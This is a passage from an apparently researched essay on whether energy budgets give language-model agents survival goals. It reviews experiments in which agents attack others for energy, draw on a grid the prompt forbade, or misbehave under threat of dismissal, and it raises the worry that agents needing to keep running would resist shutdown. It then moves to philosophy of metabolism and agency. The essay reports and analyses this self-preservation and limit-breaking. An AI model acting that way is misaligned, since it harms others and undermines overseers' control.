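In another test, the agents' task was to go north and collect treasure within 20 steps. In one version, the route crossed a poison zone, and the prompt included a warning that an agent stepping on it would die soon. When the route was safe, GPT-4o-mini complied in 50 per cent of trials, and every other model complied in all of them.

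With the poison in the way, compliance fell to 33.3 per cent for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and to 83.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

An agent that turned back did not necessarily put its life before its task, since it couldn't collect the treasure if it died on the way. The models that always complied had a progress score of about 6.7 on the poisoned route and between 12.7 and 14 on the safe one, perhaps because the poison killed them partway. The danger also had nothing to do with energy, so this test examines how agents respond to the threat of death in general rather than to a limited energy budget.

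The models that killed to stay alive were not always the ones that avoided poison, as they should have been if a single survival instinct lay behind both tests. GPT-4o did both, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials and always walked into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison but gave its energy away when starving. Masumori and Ikegami describe such differences as varied survival strategies, some favouring the individual, some its offspring and some the group. That category covers killing for energy, giving energy away and having offspring, so almost any sensible behaviour would fit it.

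### Agents that let their energy run out

Nobody seems to have repeated these tests directly with models released in 2026. The closest study is *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), which ran five simulated towns for up to 15 days. The towns started with the same roles and rules and differed only in the models that ran the agents. The agents had jobs, long-term memories and more than 120 tools, and could vote on laws. Their energy fell over time, and they had to take certain actions to regain it.

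The town that ran on GPT-5-mini recorded two crimes and lasted seven days. Fortune (2026) reported that the town's agents forgot to prioritise their own survival. The Grok 4.1 Fast town ended after about four days and 183 crimes, and seven agents died in a town with a mixture of models. Emergence AI, the company behind the project, says on its *Emergence World* page that it ran each configuration several times and that each town's general character stayed the same. So an energy budget doesn't reliably make agents keep themselves alive, even when they run on a fairly recent model.

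*LLM-Based Multi-Agent System for Simulating and Analyzing Marketing and Consumer Behavior* (2025) describes simulated shoppers whose energy fell every hour and who could no longer move or act when it reached zero. Some had only coffee for breakfast, which did not restore enough energy, and others tried to buy food from places that didn't exist. Because the agents did not reliably respond to low energy on their own, the designers made the system plan again, with a stricter prompt about food, whenever an agent's energy dropped below 20.

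### Changing the budget and changing the goal

If the budget drives behaviour, changing its size should change what agents do. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, tested this with 16 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents on a 9-by-9 grid. The prompt contained no advice about strategy or survival. Agents used 2 to 7 units of food per turn, depending on the run, and died when they ran out.

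The number of attacks fell as food requirements rose, from 76 and 85 in two runs at 2 units to 19 in the run at 7 units. But the agents that needed the most food died so fast that the game ended after 20 turns instead of 60. As a share of all actions, attacks fell only from about 12 or 13 per cent to 9 per cent. In another run at 2 units, agents could also reproduce and send messages, and there were no attacks. The map and some other rules changed too, and nearly every setting had only one run, so this is only weak evidence that the available actions affected attacks more than food requirements did.

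*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) found a clearer effect of scarcity, but its agents had been told to survive. Four copies of the same model had to last 13 turns, and each lost 1 unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery or take 10 units at a time from a power grid. The prompt forbade using the grid because it supplied hospitals and homes. When power was scarce, all four could survive if each took 2.5 units from the battery. In two easier versions, they started with enough power to last.

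Scarcity substantially increased use of the forbidden grid in nearly half of the 11 models, but use varied even more between models than it did with scarcity. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used the grid, even when it was about to run out of power, while some groups of agents used it up to 36 times in a run when they needed no extra power. Agents almost never gave power to one another.

Other agents gave energy away freely once someone changed their goal. In a simulation by Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, every token an agent generates uses energy. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) The energy used is

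C = 0.015 × T × √S,

where T is the number of tokens and S is the size of the model in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A thousand tokens use 30 units for a model of size 4 and 45 for one of size 9. Agents earn 200, 500 or 800 units by answering exam questions correctly. At zero they stop, although a donation from another agent can restart them.

The prompt told all the agents to stay active. In one condition it also told each agent to maximise its own energy, and in the other to maximise the group's total. Over five runs of each, agents with the selfish goal never donated. With the group goal, 29 per cent of one agent's actions were donations, mostly to restart two larger models that used energy faster than they earned it. This donor ran out of energy in two of the five runs, which never happened to it under the selfish goal. The energy budget and its consequences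 were the same in both conditions, so one sentence in the prompt determined whether agents gave up energy they needed to keep running.

Even with a selfish goal of survival and a prompt that stated how many units each token would use, the largest model lasted an average of only 5.2 rounds out of 30. Its responses were still long, and it used about 451 units per round, while the three small models used between 104 and 140.

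Pressure can also change behaviour when the agent has no energy store. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), a threat of dismissal if a company kept losing money was enough to make the agent managing its accounts misbehave. In *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026), agents running simulated businesses chose different tools once the business was losing money, though the budget belonged to the business and did not pay for the agents' own operation.

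### OpenLife

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) studied six agents on the internet instead of in a grid, and reports on about twelve weeks of their activity, up to mid-June 2026. Two agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4 and one on Gemma 4. They had long-term memories and could publish their work online and receive payments. Each use of the model reduced the agent's budget, and an empty budget counted as death. Nobody gave the agents tasks, though people created accounts for them, repaired failures and made changes that the agents requested.

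The starting balance was 600 dollars, and no agent earned enough to replenish it before it ran out. From 9 May the researchers gave the agents an allowance of 15 dollars a day to keep them running. On day 85 a stranger paid 5 dollars for a book of essays that one agent had compiled and put up for sale. This was the first money any of the agents had earned without an assigned task.

Part of the difficulty was that websites are designed for people and ask for phone numbers or proof that the visitor isn't a machine. But Masumori and colleagues also found that models that competently solve the problems they are given were much worse at finding the ones they had to solve to keep running. At first, for instance, a timer woke one agent every five minutes, and it used most of its daily budget waking up at night and going back to sleep, so the researchers lengthened the interval.

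The agents became more active without being prompted. Masumori and colleagues counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written to the agent in the previous 15 minutes. In the early weeks almost all messages were replies, but later most were spontaneous.

This is hard to attribute to the budget, because the researchers had also rewritten the prompt. They had built OpenLife on OpenClaw, a program for running agents. Its standard prompt described the agent as a personal assistant, and stated that it had no independent goals and must not pursue self-preservation. In late April they removed that instruction and the agents' habit of staying silent when idle, and told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". They also changed the label "Assistant" to "Self" in the conversation records that the agents read. Spontaneous activity then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues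 acknowledge that they can't separate emergent behaviour from the effect of this rewording. They add that the agents sometimes came across the project's description of them as artificial life.

The order of events suggests that the prompt's wording, rather than the threat of running out, led the agents to act spontaneously. They had a budget from the start but mostly waited for messages until the prompt changed. When the allowance made running out less of a threat, they wrote less in total, but the spontaneous share stayed high. That share should have fallen if the threat had been driving the spontaneous activity. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers were adding new software throughout and the allowance also limited how much the agents could do each day.

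### A small model that pays for every token

Li's 2026 preprint *Metabolic Self-Organization* applies an energy budget to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model small enough to run on a laptop. Generating tokens drains a limited store of energy by an amount that depends on a proxy for variational free energy, a statistical quantity rather than a thermodynamic one. The model's input also includes feedback about its energy, a crude counterpart of hunger. Li hypothesizes that being able to run out of energy can give rise to agency.

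Li ran seven experiments. The main results were:

- With the feedback, the model lasted more than 31 steps instead of about 20. In an ablation that removed the feedback, it collapsed within 13.
- Under random disturbances that drifted gradually, it lasted 20.5 steps on average. Under white noise, in which each disturbance is independent of the last, it lasted 8.6. Li reports odds of about 1 in 10^11 of so large a difference arising by chance, and concludes that the timing of disturbances mattered more than their size.
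- There was a floor of about 3.2 nats, or 4.6 bits, on how far the model could compress.
- Without the feedback, the free-energy measure changed by 0.0043 for each unit of energy. With it, the change was only 0.0004.

The ablation is good evidence that the feedback matters, but the last result makes it less likely that it works like hunger. Li describes the model as constantly frugal, because its free energy hardly depended on how much energy it had left. When starving, Egbert's simulated bacterium moved differently, and Keramati and Gutkin's agent valued a meal more. A model that is equally economical whether its store is full or empty will last longer, but it isn't adjusting its behaviour to its need.

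The extra text may have made the model's output more predictable, regardless of the energy information it contained. Removing the feedback can't test this explanation, because it removes both the text and the information. Giving the model a false energy reading in the same format would separate their effects. Li also concludes that a "functional self-boundary" emerged spontaneously, but this claim goes well beyond what the survival times support, since a program with a simple rule for writing less would also last longer.

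### Budgets that only stop a program

Most spending limits on agents have nothing to do with goals. Cloud computing companies charge by use, so an agent that works through the night can run up a large bill. Willison (2026), in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, asks for limits that cut a service off once it has spent a set amount. Amazon introduced one in September 2026 that pauses a project for the rest of the month. This is a metabolic constraint only in the loosest sense, because the project can't earn more, the agent inside it need not know about the limit, and the owner can undo the pause.

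Some engineers describe such limits in biological terms. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) compares managing an agent's resources to the work of mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, and running out to ischaemia, a loss of blood supply. The design is meant to keep software reliable and stop endless loops, and an agent that tried to extend its own budget would count as a failure of it.

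Blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly, allow a stricter arrangement in which a program holds money that it must spend to keep running. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, ran a small neural network on a test version of the Solana blockchain. Each cycle deducts a charge from the network's account, and the next cycle can run only if the balance is above zero. In one run the network paid this charge through 168 updates. This is only half of a metabolism, because the network earns nothing. Its 416 weights also never change, so it can't learn to keep its spending within its balance.

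Suzuki also describes an earlier program by Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami that did have to earn money. It was a contract on the Ethereum blockchain that sold digital collectibles and used the proceeds to pay for copies of itself. Buyers' choices determined which versions multiplied. The contract is more like the evolving programs of the 1990s than like OpenLife, because it followed fixed code, whereas OpenLife's agents had to work out how to earn money and mostly could not.

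### Three explanations

The budget, the human text the models learned from, or the prompt could explain these agents' survival behaviour.

The budget can shape a language-model agent in fewer ways than it could shape evolving or learning agents. In PolyWorld, running out of energy removed creatures and their genes. In Yoshida's experiment, changes in energy served as the reward. In most of the language-model studies, the model's weights apparently stay fixed, so until the budget runs out, it can affect what the agent does next only through what the agent reads about it.

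An agent with a memory, though, can read about its past failures and does seem to learn from them. When Hansen and colleagues removed all records of earlier rounds, hard questions rose from 38 to 57 per cent of those that selfish agents attempted. One small model that had never exhausted its budget before now did so in one of five runs. Evidently the agents had been using their losses to judge which risks to take. But the prompt had already given them the goal of staying active, so they were learning only how to achieve it.

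Masumori and Ikegami favour the explanation that the agents learned this behaviour from human text. People write a great deal about food, danger and competition, and a model that learns to predict such writing may reproduce the reasoning in it. Pasichnyk similarly calls the training data a kind of genetic memory. This would explain why agents forage from the first step. It also fits the apologetic tone of some attackers. One wrote to its target, "I am forced to attack due to my low energy. No hard feelings," and a need for energy alone would not explain the apology.

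Training on human text doesn't explain why models differ, however. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 come from the same company and presumably learned from similar text, yet GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials and GPT-4.1 in none. The further training that turns a model into an assistant probably accounts for much of this difference. Human writing contains both self-sacrifice and murder, so it can explain Claude 3.5 Haiku's generosity as easily as GPT-4o's violence. It is a better explanation of what models can do than of which option they choose.

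The prompt is the best-supported explanation for that choice. When Hansen and colleagues changed one sentence about the goal, agents began giving away energy they needed. The game sentence may have had a similar effect on GPT-4o, and OpenLife's agents became more active just after their prompt was rewritten. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, since the same roles and rules led to very different towns when the model changed.

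The explanations are partly compatible. A prompt that mentions death can call up patterns from human writing, and a falling energy level can turn an ordinary prompt into a description of an emergency. The evidence so far suggests that models learn the behaviour from human text and later training, and that the prompt strongly affects whether they show it. A low budget can intensify the behaviour in some models. None of these studies shows an energy budget giving a language model a survival goal that it didn't already have from its training or instructions.

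### How to tell them apart

*SocioVerse2* (2026) runs Sugarscape once with fixed rules and once with a language model, and gives both the same observations and actions. This is a useful starting point for experiments that vary the wording of the rules and what happens when an agent's store is empty. Researchers would also need to carry agents' memories from run to run or copy the agents that last longest, because otherwise the agents would have little chance to learn from the budget.

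| Change | If the budget is responsible | If human text is responsible | If the prompt is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the same rules plainly, without words such as "die" and "kill" | Little change | Little change while the situation is still recognisable | Survival behaviour drops sharply |
| Disguise the rules with invented words, then let agents learn over many runs | It drops, then returns as they learn | It drops and stays low | It drops and stays low |
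| Keep the original prompt, but let agents with an empty store carry on, over many runs | It fades as they learn that nothing happens | It persists | It persists |

The disguise would have to be good, because a capable model might recognise a story about hunger even if the words were invented. The researchers should ask the model afterwards what it thought the situation was. A network never trained on text would be a useful comparison, because any foraging it developed could not have come from human writing.

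Another control would be to tell the model that it is steering a stranger's robot, with the same energy store and the same risk of running out. If the model forages just as carefully for the stranger, its knowledge of how to keep a robot running would explain its behaviour, and we need not suppose that it is protecting itself.

All of this would take many more than six trials. Researchers would need about 93 trials of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the attack rate from 50 to 30 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

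## Is a simulated energy budget enough for an agent to have goals of its own?

Larger trials could show that an energy budget makes language-model agents forage. They could not show that foraging was the agents' own goal, because a program can act as if it needs food without needing any. The dispute over what counts as a need grew out of an older one about life. In the 1990s some researchers in artificial life, including Ray, held that the creatures in their simulations were literally alive. Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, replied by distinguishing three senses of metabolism:

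- Energy dependence: the creature exists only while it has a supply of energy.
- An energy store of its own: the creature collects a finite amount of energy, uses it up by acting, and dies when none is left. This sense takes the creature's body for granted.
- Self-building: the creature uses energy and matter to make and maintain its body as well as to act.

| Sense of metabolism | Simulated creature | Battery robot | Cell |
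|---|---|---|---|
| Energy dependence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An energy store of its own | No, only a simulated one | Yes | Yes |
| Self-building | No | No | Yes |

As Ray and others pointed out, a simulated creature depends on energy because it disappears if someone unplugs the computer. Elmer and Elsie, two wheeled "tortoises" that Grey Walter built around 1950, stored real energy in batteries and interrupted what they were doing to recharge. But only self-building counts as metabolism in the biologist's sense, and this excludes both simulated creatures and, as Boden put it in work published in 1999, robots without a biochemistry.

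Boden was asking what is alive, so her answer does not by itself settle what can have goals. Someone who thinks that only living things have goals needs a further argument.

### What a number in memory can't do

The computer game *Creatures*, released in 1996, gave its inhabitants 255 virtual chemicals, whose reactions represented digestion, hormones and immunity. A creature's simulated glucose affected its behavior, but as Boden points out, neither the glucose nor the metabolism was real. Like the random walker's store, most simulated energy budgets build and repair nothing. A computer stores a 0 as securely as a 100, so a starving creature is in as good a physical condition as a full one.

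The designer also decides that the creature dies when its energy store reaches zero. A programmer could rewrite the store as a deficit that rises with every step, falls with every meal and kills the creature at 100, and the creature would behave exactly as before. Learning does not let the creature decide this for itself. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes evaluating one's own behaviour from setting the criteria for success. A reinforcement learner can evaluate a whole course of action by its consequences, which a thermostat can't, but the person who wrote the reward still sets the criteria.

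The computer running a simulation needs electricity, but nothing a simulated creature eats helps supply it, and the computer keeps running whether or not the creature eats. OpenLife's agents come closer to a real dependence, since the money they earn could pay for the computing they use. Even so, an agent's bankruptcy would not damage its model or the provider's machines.

### Jaeger's argument that algorithms only mimic agency

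Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, develops objections like these into a general argument about programs on ordinary computers. An organism produces and maintains its own parts, so its primary goal, to go on existing, comes from its own organisation. An algorithm gets its instructions, data and target from people, even when the target is as abstract as completing phrases in some language.

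Jaeger also argues that cells lack the separation between software and hardware that engineers build into computers so that one machine can run many programs. A cell's genome specifies the enzymes that copy and read it. These enzymes work only after folding into the right shape, which depends on conditions inside the cell that the genome does not encode. A program, by contrast, never makes the processor that runs it. It uses no energy to persist, and people can store, erase and reload it as often as they like.

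Jaeger adds that organisms live in a "large world", where they must work out for themselves which features matter, while an algorithm receives data that someone has already put into a definite form. This difference is more relevant to intelligence than to goals, because an algorithm could be very good at poorly defined problems and still have no goal of its own.

An agent's norms aren't derived just because a designer set its target. Jaeger thinks that artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come out of a biological laboratory. If biologists designed a cell down to the last gene, by his account it would still have its own goals once it was producing itself. Who set the target matters less than whether the agent's activity now maintains the thing whose survival sets the norm.

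The fact that a program can be stored and restarted does not settle the question either. A frozen spore may have no metabolic activity at all, and Boden is willing to call it alive as long as it can start again. (Maturana and Varela disagree, since for them any interruption of autopoiesis is death.) Reloading a program from a backup differs from reviving a spore because it undoes the damage of starvation and leaves the program no worse off, which nobody can do for a starved bacterium.

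### Building a body and using one

A robot avoids some of these objections because its battery really runs down, but Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) help to explain what it still lacks. They argue that in the simplest organisms, self-construction and action are two aspects of one organisation. A bacterium's swimming is itself metabolic and works by the same kinds of material change as its internal processes. As some groups of organisms grew larger and came to depend on movement, they developed a specialised system for sensing and moving. This system operates separately from metabolism, but metabolism still builds it.

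The separation goes much further in a robot. It has a system for sensing and movement, but nothing in the robot builds that system. Moreno and Etxeberria ask whether people could build an organisation like the natural one in such machines, and whether agency could rest on different principles. Much of the later debate is divided between these two questions.

Adding living tissue to a robot does not answer either question. *From Maps to Metabolism* describes a mobile robot controlled by a culture of rat neurons, which received signals from the robot's surroundings and sent commands back. The system gave no evidence of independent agency, but this is only weak evidence that it had none, since it is unclear what would have counted as a sign of agency. The robot still illustrates why living material might not be enough, because the neurons, like the bacteria in an EcoBot, did not maintain the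 machine.

### Rosen's closed loop

The strictest requirement in this debate comes from Robert Rosen. In Aristotle's terms, an efficient cause is whatever carries out a change, as an enzyme does when it converts one molecule into another. A system is closed to efficient causation if it makes all of its own efficient causes. Food and energy still come from outside. Rosen's scheme has three steps:

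1. A process f turns food, A, into products, B.
2. A process Φ uses B to replace f as it wears out.
3. A process β replaces Φ.

If something else had to replace β, and another thing had to replace that, the list would never end. Rosen avoided this by supposing that one of the products in B also acts as β, so the system makes every process it needs.

*From Maps to Metabolism* cites a proof by Rosen's student Aloisius Louie that this closure is all or nothing, and concludes that gradually adding parts could never turn a machine into a living system. That doesn't follow, because the last part added could complete the closure, just as one more person can complete a ring of people holding hands. Life presumably arose from chemistry that lacked closure, so some series of steps must be able to produce it.

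It is also hard to say what must be inside the loop. Some human enzymes need vitamin B12, which only certain microbes make. A defender of Rosen can count the vitamin as food, but then it is less clear why a robot's spare parts could not count too.

Closure alone does not explain success and failure, so *From Maps to Metabolism* adds Bickhard's account of error. On this account, representing something means anticipating what one could do next, and the anticipation is correct if acting on it helps the system maintain itself. So a bacterium that swims towards a molecule it can't use has made a mistake by its own standard. The paper is mainly about consciousness. It allows that a non-biological system with the right physical organisation could be conscious, but denies that running a program could be enough.

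### A forager with a failing controller

Most of the objections so far apply to a forager whose store is only a number, so a harder case is one whose low energy also damages its own controller. Suppose that the controller is a network of connections, of which a fraction q work. The forager needs one working connection to detect an item of food and another to steer towards it, so it gathers energy at a rate proportional to q². It spends this energy at once on repairing connections picked at random, of which a fraction 1 − q are broken. Meanwhile, 16 per cent of the working connections fail each day. In suitable units, the daily change in q is

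Δq = Rq²(1 − q) − 0.16q,

where R measures how rich the surroundings are.

At R = 1, the controller holds steady at q = 0, q = 0.2 and q = 0.8. A forager with half its connections working (q = 0.5) repairs 0.125 of the network each day and loses 0.08, so it recovers. A forager with a tenth working (q = 0.1) repairs only 0.009 and loses 0.016, so it declines until it can no longer forage. If R falls below 0.64, every forager declines.

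A forager must die when q drops below 0.2, although this limit isn't written into the code. It follows from how the controller finds food and how food repairs the controller, at least within the simulation, much as the protocell's limit follows from its reactions. This forager therefore largely meets the objections about repair and the designer's choice of zero.

It does not answer the objection about hardware, because the memory that records a broken connection is itself undamaged. A robot could answer it better if it kept what it had learned only in the kind of memory most computers use for working data. These memory chips leak electric charge, so circuits have to rewrite the data many times a second. When the battery went flat, the robot would lose what it had learned, whether or not anyone had written a rule about death.

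An unsaved document on a laptop is just as fragile, and nobody thinks it has goals. But unlike the robot's controller, which finds the charger, the document does nothing to keep the laptop charged. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* asks whether self-maintenance in an artificial agent should mean maintaining its battery state, its hardware integrity or its learned competence. This robot would maintain its charge and its competence, but not its motors and chips, which would wear out.

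| | What ends its activity | What its food or charge renews | What others must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain forager | A line of code | A number | Everything else |
| Forager with a failing controller | Decline of the controller | Simulated connections | The repair rule, the simulated body, the computer |
| Robot with leaky memory | A flat battery | Its charge and what it has learned | Its chips, motors and battery |
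| Bacterium | Chemical breakdown | Its enzymes, membrane and flagella | Food and tolerable surroundings |

### Is the right organisation enough?

Many defenders of the metabolic view hold that life depends on organisation, not on particular materials. Jaeger agrees, and accepts that programs can emulate autopoiesis. In a simulation that Milan Zeleny published in 1977, catalysts turned simulated molecules into links, which joined to form a membrane that trapped the catalysts and could repair itself. If organisation is what matters, why isn't such a simulation enough for an agent to have goals of its own?

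Zeleny did not think the simulation was alive, and neither did Maturana and Varela, who required autopoiesis to take place in physical space. *From Maps to Metabolism* makes the same point with John Searle's remark that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody drenched. But a simulated calculator really does add. The question is whether having a goal depends on a substance, as being wet does, or on a pattern of cause and effect, as adding does.

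The forager with a failing controller has some of the right pattern. If its food disappears, the numbers for its connections really do change inside the computer, and its later movements change as a result. The neuroscientist Ryota Kanai argues more generally that what a mechanism does is a physical fact, whatever an observer calls it. *From Maps to Metabolism* answers that someone still has to decide which patterns count as right. That is equally true of metabolism, since bacteria and elephants have very different chemistry and someone has to decide what makes both metabolic.

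A better answer is that the physical processes in the computer are not organized in the way the simulation depicts. In a cell, the enzymes and membrane maintain each other. In the computer, the processor updates every connection and would do so equally well if the simulated forager starved. The forager's activity maintains a pattern of data, but not the physical parts that carry it. Jonas also thought of an organism as a form that persists while its matter is replaced, but an organism has to obtain that matter for itself.

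Even someone who accepts simulated organisation should hesitate to say this forager has goals of its own, because nothing in it registers q. It steers by the same rule whether it is healthy or close to collapse, so it lacks adaptivity. A typical reinforcement learner can evaluate how it is doing, but by somebody else's standard. If the forager could sense its own decline and search more carefully as a result, its behaviour would respond to a limit that arises from its own organisation. It would then be the strongest candidate for a simulated agent with its own norm, though it would still depend on a repair rule that never wears out.

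### Norms from habits

Moreno and Etxeberria's other question was whether agency could have a basis other than self-construction. *The Problem of Meaning* discusses one proposal, sensorimotor autonomy. A habit such as smoking depends on nerves, muscles and surroundings, which stay organised in a way that supports the habit partly because the person keeps smoking. If the person stops for long enough, the habit fades. The habit is therefore precarious and self-sustaining, though it does nothing for the smoker's survival and may well harm it. Di Paolo suggested that robots could acquire such habits, and with them norms, without any metabolism.

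Egbert and Barandiaran built a model of the idea in 2014. A simple simulated robot records the combinations of sensing and movement it passes through. Each record pushes the robot to repeat what it did in that situation. Records fade with time but grow stronger when the robot does something similar again, so only patterns that lead to their own repetition last. Egbert later argued that some structures in the model, which are habits rather than the robot itself, qualify as distinct individuals and can adapt to changes in ways that help them persist.

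Suppose the forager's connections strengthened with use and food made no difference to them. It might get into the habit of circling an empty corner, and each lap would be a success by the habit's norm, even as the forager's energy ran out. If hunger also damages the controller, the habit of circling destroys the controller it depends on, while a habit that leads to food helps to preserve it. The energy budget then determines which habits can last. This brings the habits' norms closer to what the forager needs, although the budget does not provide those norms.

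Appealing to habits doesn't answer the objection about simulation, however. The records fade because a programmer wrote a rule making them fade, just as the plain forager dies because of a rule. Anyone who rejects a simulated store as a source of norms ought to reject a simulated habit for the same reason. A robot might avoid the problem if its habits depended on physical parts that deteriorated without use.

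*The Problem of Meaning* also considers whether the statistical idea of minimising free energy could describe sensorimotor autonomy. Two pendulums on the same beam synchronise, and one can describe each as inferring the other's motion. The paper calls this "mere" active inference. In "adaptive" active inference, a system chooses among sequences of actions by how well it expects them to satisfy its preferences and reduce its uncertainty. A simulated bacterium has learned to find food this way.

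The distinction excludes pendulums, but not a planner whose preferences were specified by an engineer. Critics add that the mathematics assumes a symmetrical relation between agent and environment, and that it doesn't allow an agent to be changed by its history. The paper replies that systems that never settle into one stable pattern might meet the objection about history, but says that such models have yet to be built. So far, this approach is better at describing an agent that already has norms than at explaining where those norms come from.

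### Autonomy by degrees

A forager that repairs its controller seems to have more autonomy than one that only refills an energy variable, and a cell has far more than either. *A Matter of Time* tries to make such comparisons precise. It starts with a diagram of a complete self-producing organisation and deletes relations from it to produce a range of simpler systems. One system ranks above another only if it has all the other's relations and more, so some pairs cannot be ranked.

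The paper separates four conditions: rebuilding one's own constraints, tending to stay viable, adjusting behaviour in anticipation, and changing what will count as success. The forager with a failing controller partly meets the first condition, since it repairs connections but not the means of repair. It tends to stay viable while q is above 0.2. It does not anticipate anything, and its measure of success never changes. A chess program anticipates very well but rebuilds nothing, so neither system ranks above the other. On this view, asking what an agent can do for itself is more useful than asking whether it is autonomous.

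DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, criticize the idea that agency comes in degrees. They point out that the wingless ancestors of birds did not fly to a lesser degree, and that saying they did would not explain how flight evolved. This is a good warning against attributing a small degree of purpose to every thermostat. The objection is less of a problem for *A Matter of Time*, which divides autonomy into parts that can be present or absent, much as a biologist might trace feathers, hollow bones and wings separately.

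Louie's result does not rule out degrees of self-production, because closure may be all or nothing while the number of parts a system makes for itself varies. Norms may require full closure, or only enough self-maintenance for failure to have consequences. Bickhard's account of error seems to need only the latter.

### Do organisms have goals of their own?

DiFrisco and Gawne reject the assumption that a bacterium has goals of its own. Nearly everyone else in this dispute accepts it and asks whether a machine could be like a bacterium. DiFrisco and Gawne recognise two kinds of goal-directedness. One is adaptation. Bacteria swim towards sugar, for example, because natural selection favoured ancestors that did, and feedback mechanisms in the cell produce the behaviour. The other kind requires a mind that can represent a goal, as people and perhaps some other animals have. They think these two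 kinds leave nothing for a general idea of biological agency to explain.

Their main argument is that behaviour is consistent with too many goals. Animals reliably die, but it is not helpful to say that death is their goal. Males of the antechinus, a small marsupial, mate so frantically that they die soon after the breeding season, while males that researchers isolate live longer. Biologists can measure whether this frantic mating produces more offspring, but it is much less clear how they could find out whether it is good for the animal in some other sense. The example is awkward for the metabolic account, which treats staying alive as the basic goal.

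In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?*, the biologist Sonia Sultan replies to criticism of her work. She says that there is nothing "spooky" in her view of agency, which requires neither desire nor intention, and that its existence in organisms is a testable hypothesis. In 2022, she, Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh defined agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence by regulating its structures and activities in response to conditions. This definition is workable but broad. Without the word "living", it would probably include a weather station that folds away its instruments in a storm.

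The science writer Philip Ball objects on different grounds in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*. He argues that agency is something to explain, not a rival to explanation by natural selection. Selection gave foxes the tendency to chase hares, but we can't use it to predict whether a particular fox will chase a particular hare, which depends on the fox's hunger, the terrain and the risk. On this view, agency is like melting, which is real even though it consists of what molecules do.

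Ball is right that an evolutionary history doesn't explain how an animal decides. DiFrisco and Gawne can reply that they already allow for mechanisms, which physiology and neuroscience study without mentioning agency. Melting is a useful concept because it supports general laws about very different substances. Agency has no comparable laws yet, and Quanta Magazine acknowledges that there is no proper theory of it.

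Egbert and Pérez-Mercader's self-monitoring cells suggest that such a theory might predict that self-monitoring generally helps organisms cope with changes their ancestors never met. This could be tested in real bacteria, but a sceptic could still describe a positive result as a fact about feedback. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) offer the more modest defence that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter than step-by-step ones and can suggest hypotheses about how something works. That is a good reason to talk about goals, but it would apply to a chess program as well as to a cell.

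### What the sceptics' view would mean for machines

If DiFrisco and Gawne are right, lacking intrinsic norms doesn't set a machine apart from a bacterium, because the bacterium has no norms beyond what selection and mechanism provide. Self-building and closure would still distinguish living from non-living things, but they would no longer determine which have goals.

The forager with a failing controller would have no goals if a programmer had designed it by hand, however badly hunger damaged it. Its descendants might have goals if they evolved to seek food, as some of PolyWorld's creatures did. DiFrisco and Gawne describe selection in terms of heritable differences that affect survival and reproduction, which don't seem to require chemistry. Such creatures would then seek food in much the same sense as bacteria do. The energy budget would matter only as a means of selection, and a fitness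 function could replace it.

The food-seeking of language-model agents did not evolve under an energy budget, so they would need a different test, of whether they represent goals as people do. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine that claims about organisms devising their own goals are untestable except in "cognitive subjects that can report on their own mental states". Language models readily produce such reports, but they learned to do so from human text, so an agent's statement that it wants to survive is poor evidence that it does. Researchers would have to look for a representation of the goal inside the model and check that altering it changed what the agent did. An energy budget would be neither necessary nor sufficient for passing that test.

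## Should artificial agents be given needs of their own?

Engineers can already build agents that run low on energy and learn to refuel, even though philosophers don't agree on what a need is. Some researchers want engineers to build them, hoping that such agents will be more capable or will care more about others. Critics worry that an agent that needs to keep running has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

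### Does AI need hunger?

*AGI Needs Hunger*, a 2026 position paper, describes current AI systems as impressive at reasoning and planning but unmotivated, because people specify their objectives and nothing presses them to persist. It predicts that artificial general intelligence will need an "artificial hunger", like the scarcity that organisms face, to have real agency, direct its own learning and be conscious.

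Agents with no metabolic needs have become good at long tasks. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models went from completing under 5 per cent of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 to more than 40 per cent. By late 2026 the best agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Agents doing such work choose intermediate goals, notice mistakes and try other approaches, and they did so without needing an energy store that could run out.

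This counts against the idea that an unmotivated system can't act alone for long. It doesn't refute *AGI Needs Hunger*, since a person still chose each task. But if "real agency" means goals that arise from self-maintenance, agents without hunger lack it by definition, and nothing they do could count against the forecast.

The forecast about learning is easier to test. Researchers could give two copies of an agent the same computing power and no task, require only one of them to earn enough to keep running, and compare what each chooses to learn. OpenLife's agents made things nobody had assigned, including more than a thousand pieces of music by one agent, but Masumori and colleagues had no agent without a budget for comparison.

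The computational neuroscientist Gaurav Suri argues in *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation* that robots need motivation of their own to handle complex, changing problems in the physical world, and that motivation doesn't require conscious experience. Egbert and Pérez-Mercader's simulations give the first claim some support, because simulated cells that monitored their own condition coped better when their metabolism changed. But a robot can monitor its battery and joint wear without having survival as a goal.

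### From vulnerability to care

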